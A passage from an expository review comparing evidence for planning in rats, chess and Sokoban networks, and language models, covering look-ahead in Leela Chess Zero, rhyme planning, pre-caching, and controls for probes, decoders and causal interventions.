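The resemblance to VTE is weaker in language models. Goyal and colleagues gave every question in a task the same number of pauses, so their model could not control when it paused. The model in *Catch Your Breath* (2025) comes closer to VTE because it can output a "don't know" signal to request a pause. Coconut can learn when to stop its continuous thoughts, but using a fixed number of them worked about as well.

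Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop looping once its prediction had almost stopped changing. Huginn used about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths. Maths answers may contain more predictable symbols, so the extra loops on moral scenarios may not reflect deliberation over a difficult choice. Olszowiec and colleagues compared easy and hard problems of the same kind and found almost no difference in how the loops behaved. The exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where its leading prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

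These averages could hide a long search at one important token, just as a rat's average speed over a lap could hide a pause at the fork. But when a looped model stops is also a poor guide to when its choice of token is settled. Ouro's trained stopping signal came three to four loops after the choice had settled, and in another model, LoopUS, the gap was almost 17 loops. Much of what looked like thinking time in these models came after the choice, as it did in the monkeys that hesitated before reaching for a target they had already chosen.

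## Signs of look-ahead in chess networks and language models

A network can also represent the future without pausing. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network can play alone. It processes a position in one pass through its 15 layers and gives every legal move a probability. It does the same amount of computation for an obvious recapture as for a difficult sacrifice, and still plays far better than most amateurs.

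A learned policy could plausibly explain this skill without look-ahead. The network trained on the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it may have learned only which moves a search tends to find. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network also looks ahead during its single pass.

### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

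The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They counted a move by either side as one move, so the third move is the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, which looks like a blunder to anyone who hasn't seen the third move. Black has to capture the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

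Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. They kept only those in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. This is a reasonable way to test whether Leela *can* look ahead, but it reveals little about how often Leela does so in ordinary games. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17%.

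### Following the third move through the layers

Leela stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers looked for signs of future moves in the lists for the squares where those moves would happen. They ran the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer worked. They then used activation patching, which here meant copying the activity for one square in one layer from the second run into the first. They chose alterations that the smaller network barely responded to, so that simple rules of thumb would not explain the results.

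They measured the effect on the winning move's log odds:

log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

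In later layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most. Some of the information reached it through one attention head, a component that passes information between squares. Cutting that head's connection from the third-move square to the first-move square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting its other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Over successive layers, the network can work backwards from a future move, though it has no extra time to do so.

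Other heads follow how a piece moves, for example by linking a square to those a rook on it could reach. The researchers took the heads that matched the piece due to land on the third-move square and cut the connections leading out of that square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test. This result is their best evidence that Leela predicts a consequence, because the piece is not yet on that square.

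A probe could also identify the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. The Sokoban probes lacked this stricter baseline. However, the chess probe had access to the first move's landing square, and the puzzles had forced lines, so the patching results are more informative.

Jenner and colleagues showed that one future line of play influences Leela's choice of move. This is look-ahead, but it does not establish a search among alternatives, because they did not test whether Leela compares different lines.

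### Longer lines and two good moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, but they still predicted the seventh better than probes on a random network did. Patching the fifth-move square had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured the piece the player had moved and the player followed up elsewhere. It had almost no effect when the player's last move recaptured on the square where the opponent had just landed.

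The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found seemed to respond to the sequence of sacrifice, capture and follow-up wherever it came in the line of moves. A general look-ahead mechanism would do this, but so would a learned pattern that the network can apply at several points. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

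Cruz also tested alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, so later moves in both lines seem to influence its choice of first move.

This is the closest the chess experiments come to showing a comparison between lines. But the two first moves share nearly all the probability, so anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. The result would look the same if each line supported its own first move and the network chose the move with more support, without comparing where the lines led.

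### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Even successful look-ahead doesn't guarantee the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to see which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. In 45.6% of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

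Leela still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve. A probe could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. In one example, cutting the single connection from the third-move square lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the future move was supporting the right choice, but too weakly for Leela to make it.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play. When they changed the activity in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

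This supports their explanation, but the change did more than uncover solutions the network had already found. In a separate set of puzzles, the changed network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The change may have helped partly by making Leela play riskier moves, since puzzles often reward a sacrifice.

Leela has another output that estimates who will win. When the researchers gave the network the positions after the winning move and after the move Leela chose, this output rated the position after the winning move higher in 97.0% of cases. Comparing those estimates would nearly always have led the network to the right move, but in these puzzles, at least, it represented a good future without making that comparison.

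### Information computed for later, or merely useful later

The activity that a language model computes at each token remains available when it predicts later ones. Researchers can often use this activity to predict words several tokens ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possible reasons:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it doesn't help with the next token.
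- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes something to predict the next token, and it happens to help later as well.

For example, a model might detect that a text is a recipe in order to predict "flour". The same information would help it predict "oven" ten words later, even if the model had done nothing to prepare for that word.

Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because an error at a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, so each position learned only from the error in its own prediction. They call this myopic training. If a myopic model predicts text as well as an ordinary one, pre-caching can't be contributing much to the ordinary model's predictions.

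In a task designed to reward preparation, a small transformer read a series of random numbers and usually only had to repeat the latest one. At random positions, it instead had to compute sin(10x) for each of the ten previous numbers x and add up the results. Computing all ten values at once is hard for such a small network, so it does better to compute each value when its number arrives.

The ordinary models did this even when the sum came up at only 1% of positions. At that rate, a stored value has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. The ordinary model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but storing a number in case it is needed is not planning, because it doesn't involve considering any course of action.

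With real text, the difference was much smaller. The prediction error was 3.28 for an ordinary GPT-2 model, 3.40 for a myopic one, and 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier tokens. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit in a model of this size. Myopic training increased the error more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so they may rely more on pre-caching.

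*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found similar evidence for breadcrumbs in Google's Gemma 2. The features most associated with pre-caching contributed less to predictions up to five tokens ahead than features that directly helped with the next token. A probe may therefore be able to read a future word only because nearby words depend on similar information.

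The task also affects how far ahead a model carries information. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that produced strings from an artificial grammar mainly carried information about the next few tokens before they began. Models that had to find paths carried more information about later steps. Measuring this information does not show whether a model compared several paths or used the information to choose one.

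### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming is a better test because the last word of a line limits which words can sensibly come before it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The researchers broke the model's activity into features, each of which roughly stands for one concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead produced "His hunger was a powerful habit." The edit changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like", which set up the comparison.

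In 25 other poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan its rhymes, or their method may have missed some features.

Two candidate words were active here, so the model had not simply recalled a single target. Still, the carrot and the rhyme could have activated both words by association. The experiment did not show that the model predicted how a line ending in each word would turn out and chose the better one. To test this, researchers could ask for a very short line that only one of the candidates would fit. If the activity at the line break shifted towards that word before the model began the line, that would suggest the model takes into account whether it can reach each ending.

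### How common is this kind of planning?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require that a model's representation of a future word both cause the model to produce that word later and shape the preceding words so that it fits. They argue that reading a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show planning, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs but no need to plan.

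Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "accountant" next, a model must first choose "an" instead of "a". The smallest models always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters usually chose correctly. Suppressing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features in the middle-sized models corrected many of their mistakes. This is good evidence that a future word affects an earlier one, but the models only had to recall one suitable noun, not compare alternatives.

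The same models showed little planning in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any more likely than the original words did.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they made this edit at a single token near the end of the first line:

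new activity = old activity + 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

In one couplet, this changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left. They repeated the test with unedited lines, and the model produced the original rhyme about as often as it had produced the new rhyme from the edited lines. All the models did better than chance on the unedited lines, so the earlier words helped lead to the rhyme.

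A difference between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both influences. But their edit could have changed the topic, since many words that end in "-ight" concern light and darkness. A change of topic could make such a rhyme more likely even if the model had not planned it.

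In most of the models, edits worked mainly at the last word of the first line. An edit there may have the same effect as ending the line with a different word, so the new rhyme alone doesn't show that the model had chosen a word in advance. Edits at the line break, where Anthropic's researchers found the planned words in Claude, worked well mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked more closely at that difference. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, probes could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, the swap produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, although this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. The swap had almost no effect in the other models, because they kept using the last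 word of the first line.

In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from that word to the line break. They swapped one rhyme for another but did not test whether the model had compared several possible endings. Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters doesn't use it.

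## From readable futures to planning: the standards of each field

Suppose an agent in a T-shaped maze gets food only when it alternates between the left and right arms. It remembers the direction of its last turn and turns the other way. If its memory holds "left", it will turn right. An experimenter who decodes this memory as the agent approaches the fork can therefore predict the next turn correctly every time, even though the agent never looks ahead.

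Because the task is regular, the same memory also predicts turns far in the future. The turn *k* trips from now is the opposite of the agent's last turn if *k* is odd, and the same if *k* is even. The decoder can therefore predict the hundredth turn from now as accurately as the next one, without any look-ahead by the agent.

In an alternation task, Tang and colleagues' rats chose correctly on 81% of outward runs. A decoder that read only a perfect memory of the last turn would therefore have predicted the next turn 81% of the time. A decoder has to be right more often than that to show that the activity contains more than memory.

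Mistakes can also help to separate memory from intention. Suppose a rat that should alternate between arms went left last time and wrongly goes left again. A memory of the last turn would predict a right turn, while a signal for the coming turn would predict the left turn the rat makes. But if the rat went wrong because it misremembered its last turn, the faulty memory would also predict the left turn.

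Alternation also makes rejected options hard to recognise, because the arm a rat should reject is always the one it visited last. The activity that Kay and colleagues found for the rejected arm could therefore have been a memory of the previous run.

### What a decoder leaves open

A successful decoder shows that information is present in the activity, but not what format the information has, whether the animal or network uses it, or whether anything evaluates the future it predicts. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against the assumption that decodable information is strong evidence of what the brain represents. They call this false assumption the "decoder's dictum".

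Their main examples come from vision. A decoder can use scans of the primary visual cortex to identify which way a striped pattern is tilted, even though each point in the scan is too coarse to separate the columns of cells that respond to different tilts. Researchers still disagree about what the decoder picks up, and one candidate is activity caused by the edges of the picture. Direction of motion is also easier to decode from this area than from a later one where more cells respond to it. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* makes the related point that how much information seems available depends on the decoding method. The rest of the brain may not be able to read the same patterns.

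A plan has to represent future actions, so the format of a neural representation matters. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reviews work on splitter cells, whose firing reflects the rat's past or coming route. Suppose a rat starts in the south arm of a plus-shaped maze, and a cell there fires more before runs to the west than before runs to the east. The cell might represent the goal, the whole route, the fact that food is in the west today, or an instruction to turn left. The route could be part of a plan, but the instruction could come from a learned policy.

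The review also describes a real counterpart of the memory-only agent. When rats alternated without a break, 41% to 44% of place cells on the central stem fired differently on left and right runs, although the rats could do this task without the hippocampus. When the experimenters added a delay before the stem, the rats needed the hippocampus, but only 4% to 15% of the cells on the stem fired differently on left and right runs.

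Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus carried the information across the delay and another region then took over. The finding that 32% of cells distinguished the runs during the delay supports this. Training may matter too, since in a different experiment, rats that had learned both versions of the task showed the signal in 58% of cells on the stem after a delay.

Even in the version without a delay, an intact rat may use the signal. *Trajectory-modulated hippocampal neurons persist throughout memory-guided navigation* points out that other regions can take over after a lesion. It cites mice that could not recall an old fear memory when experimenters silenced the hippocampus briefly before the test, but could when the silencing lasted much longer.

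### Controls for chance, drift and posture

Neuroscientists guard against chance results mainly by testing a decoder on held-out trials, which were not used to train it, and by comparing its score with scores from shuffled data. The memory-only agent's decoder passes both tests, since it works on new trials and its score falls to about 50% when the turns are shuffled. These controls can show that a relationship is real, but they can't show whether the decoder relies on a memory of the past or a representation of the future.

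Tests of what neurons represent can fail to rule out chance if brain activity drifts. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random through a session. A standard method for finding neurons that represent the value of an action wrongly identified 42% of these neurons as value neurons, when chance should have produced just under 10%. The method also identified 42% of simulated neurons that really did represent value.

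The method fails because an action's value also changes slowly as the animal learns. Two slow trends often correlate by chance, and a test that treats every trial as independent counts one coincidence many times. Shuffling individual trials doesn't solve this, because it removes the drift and makes the comparison data more random than the real data. A better comparison uses behaviour from other sessions, which has similar slow trends but no link to the recorded neurons.

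Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a stricter test to recordings from the basal ganglia and could not detect the value signals that earlier work had reported. A later study, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, accepts that slow changes make such signals hard to demonstrate.

Drift could mislead a decoder of a rat's goal in the same way. If food stays on the left for the first half of a session and on the right for the second, the decoder might only be distinguishing early activity from late activity. Held-out trials from the same two halves would not reveal this, but moving the food back to the left at the end and testing the decoder on those trials would.

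The choice of shuffle matters for replay too. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* explains that place cells often fire in bursts, so neighbouring spikes are not independent. A shuffle that breaks up the bursts can make ordinary activity look like significant replay.

Another problem is that a rat about to turn left may already be running slightly to the left or facing that way. In one early experiment that Duvelle and colleagues describe, 94% of place cells on the stem fired differently on left and right runs. The figure fell to 67% once the analysis accounted for speed, head direction and position across the track.

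### Controls for the probe

Machine-learning researchers worry more that the probe itself computes the answer. Bush and colleagues addressed this in Sokoban by training the same probes on the raw board, and those probes did much worse. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a different check for probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model's activity.

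They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same throughout, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. The language model has never learned these labels. A probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined selectivity as:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
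|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the largest one can learn nearly any set of labels, so its accuracy is little evidence about the language model.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activity encodes the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises how Hewitt and Liang built the control. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The two tasks therefore differ in more than whether the model has learned them.

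Bush and colleagues' smallest probes had little capacity to memorise, but selectivity can't show whether an agent is planning or relying on memory. A probe of the memory-only agent would be highly selective because it needs to read just one number.

### Removing what the probe found

To test whether a network uses some information, researchers can remove it and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context:

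1. They trained a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activity.
2. They deleted the directions in the activity that the probe relied on.
3. They trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no probe did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. They measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

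| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could easily detect where phrases start, but BERT did just as well without that information. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer, since it was removed just before the output. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relationship with how much removing the property hurt BERT's performance, although six is too few to rule one out.

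Removal can be imprecise. Deleting 585 directions does a lot of damage whatever they contain, as the random control shows. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the property back to the network and retrained its output stage. This restored most of the lost accuracy for part of speech but less for grammatical relations between words, so deleting the grammatical relations had probably removed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, the original procedure did less damage than deleting random directions. This did not happen with two newer methods.

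Nobody can delete a single decoded variable from a rat's hippocampus in this way, because silencing neurons removes everything they represent.

The memory-only agent would also pass a removal test, because it can't alternate without its memory. It would even appear to pass an editing test, because changing its memory of the last turn from "left" to "right" would make it turn left instead of right. Removal and editing can show that an agent uses a piece of information, but not that it predicts or evaluates anything. The Sokoban edits are better evidence because the network worked out the rest of a new route from changes to a few squares.

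### When an intervention works for the wrong reason

An intervention in one part of the brain can change behaviour through another part. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird experiment in which silencing a forebrain region disrupted behaviour, possibly by causing abnormal activity in a region further along the pathway. The behaviour recovered once that second region had adjusted. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains that silencing a region with drugs or light can exaggerate its importance if the effect spreads too far, or hide its importance if part of the region is spared.

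Gobbo and colleagues found that silencing the hippocampus in the start box impaired only map-based choices. But the silencing could have disturbed another region that only the rats using a map relied on.

Interventions can also put a brain into a state it would not normally reach. *Asymmetric effects of activating and inactivating cortical interneurons* warns that large changes to the activity of inhibitory neurons may push the cortex close to silence or towards epileptic activity. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* says that it is an emerging challenge to change activity only in patterns that a circuit naturally produces.

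*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the same problem arises in networks. Suppose the activity of two units always falls within a circle of radius 1. In one natural state their values are 1 and 0, and in another they are 0 and 1. Copying the first unit's value from the first state into the second gives 1 and 1. This point is 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle, so the network never normally reaches this state. That may not matter if later layers ignore the difference, but the intervention can mislead if the new state activates a pathway that the network never normally uses.

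*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) gives an example with three units, shown here with invented numbers. Unit A copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit B is always zero. Unit C also copies the input, and the output is C plus twice B. An input of 1 therefore gives an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives an output of 5.

An experimenter runs the network on 1, then edits A and B so that their average matches its value from the run on 5. The average has to rise from 0.5 to 2.5, so the edit adds 2 to each unit. B is now 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the right answer, but the edit produced it through B, which never responds to real input. Copying only B's value from the run on 5 would reveal the problem, because B is zero in both runs and the output would not change.

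Something similar can happen in real language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case from the same work in which changing one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's entire activity changed that preference by only 8%. A part having a much larger effect than the whole is a warning sign, although other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

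In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured the risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved normally. Liu and Chen then searched automatically for edits that would switch the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". With three of the four kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful edits on this task worked mainly through the planted pathways. Checking how unusual the edited activity looked was a poor way to identify these edits.

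The problem seemed rare in two families of models without planted pathways, affecting at most 0.8% of successful edits. When the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer, about 30% of successes on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B depended on unusual activity. These figures may be too low, because the check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range.

The main Sokoban edits are less vulnerable than edits found by this kind of search, because Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict the agent's moves, not to find edits that would change them. But at every step they renewed the marks that closed the short route, and this may have kept the network in an unusual state throughout the level.

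### Rats, the Sokoban agent and the memory-only agent

The table compares the evidence for rats and the Sokoban agent, with the memory-only agent as a check on the questions themselves.

| Question | Rats | Sokoban agent | Memory-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the pause costly and selective? | Yes. It uses up time and is more common when behaviour has to change | Partly. It costs points and comes mostly early in a level, but may not favour the levels where it helps | It doesn't pause |
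| Can researchers decode the future? | Yes, both places ahead and the coming turn | Yes, for each square of the board | Yes |
| Does the activity represent rejected options? | Yes, but a default rhythm or memory could explain it | Yes, in selected examples | Yes, because it rejects the arm it remembers |
| Does the content predict the choice? | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Does editing the content redirect the choice? | Nobody has tested this at a fork | Yes | Yes |
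| Does behaviour adapt to a changed goal or blocked path? | Yes, but the pause may not be responsible | Partly. It finds routes around new walls, but nobody has changed a target's value | No |

The memory-only agent gets a "yes" on four of the six questions, so those four answers can't establish planning, even together. The agent would also pause if its memory were slow. Only the last question clearly shows that it isn't planning, because it would still go to the left arm on every second trip if the food there became unattractive.

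Adaptation is where the evidence for rats is strongest, though it also needs careful testing because habits that use the right cue can look like adaptation. Rats pass revaluation and detour tests, and Gobbo and colleagues' map-based rats learned a new food location every day. But those results do not show that the rats were looking ahead during a pause. An experiment could connect adaptation to looking ahead by changing the value of the food, then recording whether activity at the fork changes before the rat chooses.

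In rats, whether content predicts choice depends on the brain region and the method used to study it. Hippocampal sweeps to the two arms did not reliably predict the turn, while prefrontal sequences did. The sweeps also alternate at corners where a rat has no choice. In the Sokoban agent, content does predict choice, but this is less impressive than it looks because the probes were trained on the agent's own later moves, so any good probe would predict them.

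The column for rats also combines results from different animals, mazes and brain regions. Most of the Sokoban evidence comes from two closely related networks, so the Sokoban answers are more likely than the rat answers to describe one process.

### Access, sample and prior belief

Researchers can save a network, return it to the same state and run it on the same position with and without an edit. They can't do this with a rat, which has gained another lap of experience by the time it returns to the fork. They also record from only a small part of its brain. In Nakano and colleagues' analysis, only 21 hippocampal cells strongly fired on alternate theta cycles as the rat ran out towards the fork. Researchers will miss any evaluation of options that happens in cells they didn't record.

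Failing to find information is therefore more telling in a network than in a rat, though not conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complex format. Full access to a network also makes it easy to try many edits and report the ones that work, or to use a search to find them, as Liu and Chen did.

The two fields also differ, less obviously, in their samples. Network experiments can include thousands of games but only one network. Bush and colleagues made each of their two sets of 200 editing levels by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The variation they reported came from repeating the edits on the same agent with five versions of the probes. A neuroscientist would consider this a study of one animal, like Nakano and colleagues' analysis of the M-maze recordings.

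Because rats share a common anatomy, a second rat will almost certainly have place cells and a theta rhythm, but a second network might solve the task differently even with the same design and training. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this concern by finding similar circuits in four more Sokoban networks, though most work on trained networks does not include such a check.

People also start with different beliefs about rats and networks. There is good reason to expect rats to plan, given their performance on other tests. Nakano and colleagues also cite evidence that people with amnesia from hippocampal damage have trouble imagining new experiences. For a network built without a world model, learned rules of thumb are the more natural first guess. Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter:

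odds of planning after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence for planning is how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent plans than if it doesn't. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a rat is planning at the fork and a 20% chance that a network is planning in Sokoban, then sees evidence with a strength of four for each. The odds for the rat rise from 4 to 16, a probability of 94%. The odds for the network rise from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%. They end up convinced about the rat and undecided about the network, although they applied the same standard to both.

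The strength can also be as low as one. In a strict alternation task, a decodable next turn is just as likely without look-ahead as with it, so it should not change anyone's mind. The starting belief depends on the exact claim, since it may be very likely that rats can plan but less likely that a well-practised rat is planning during a particular pause.

### Should both fields meet the same standard?

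The best reason to use one standard for rats and networks is that planning is defined by what an agent does with information, not by what the agent is made of. Bush and colleagues present their definition of planning as similar to the one in neuroscience. If decoding a route from a network isn't enough to show that it plans, then decoding a sweep from a rat's brain shouldn't be enough either.

One objection is that some tests are possible only in networks. If researchers could say that something plans only after editing its plan, they couldn't say it of any animal, or even of a person choosing a chess move. Revaluation tests gave psychologists good evidence of planning long before anyone could decode a hippocampal sweep.

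The rival explanations also differ between the two fields. Head direction is a serious problem when decoding a rat's choice but irrelevant to a Sokoban network, which receives the whole board at once. Plans may also take different forms. The Sokoban network's routes grow from boxes and targets at the same time, so a test that looked for a sequence running forwards from the agent would miss much of its planning.

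These are good reasons to use different methods, but they don't justify drawing different conclusions from equally strong evidence. Researchers in both fields can ask the same questions and choose controls that test the most likely alternative explanations. When they can't run a test, they can leave that question open and rely on other evidence, as psychologists do with revaluation.

Under a shared standard, neuroscientists would compare a decoder that predicts future choices from neural activity with one that uses only the animal's last choice and posture. Machine-learning researchers would change the value of a goal after training, as well as edit the network's activity. Both could first run their analysis on a simulated agent that only remembers its last turn, and reject any test of planning that this agent passes.
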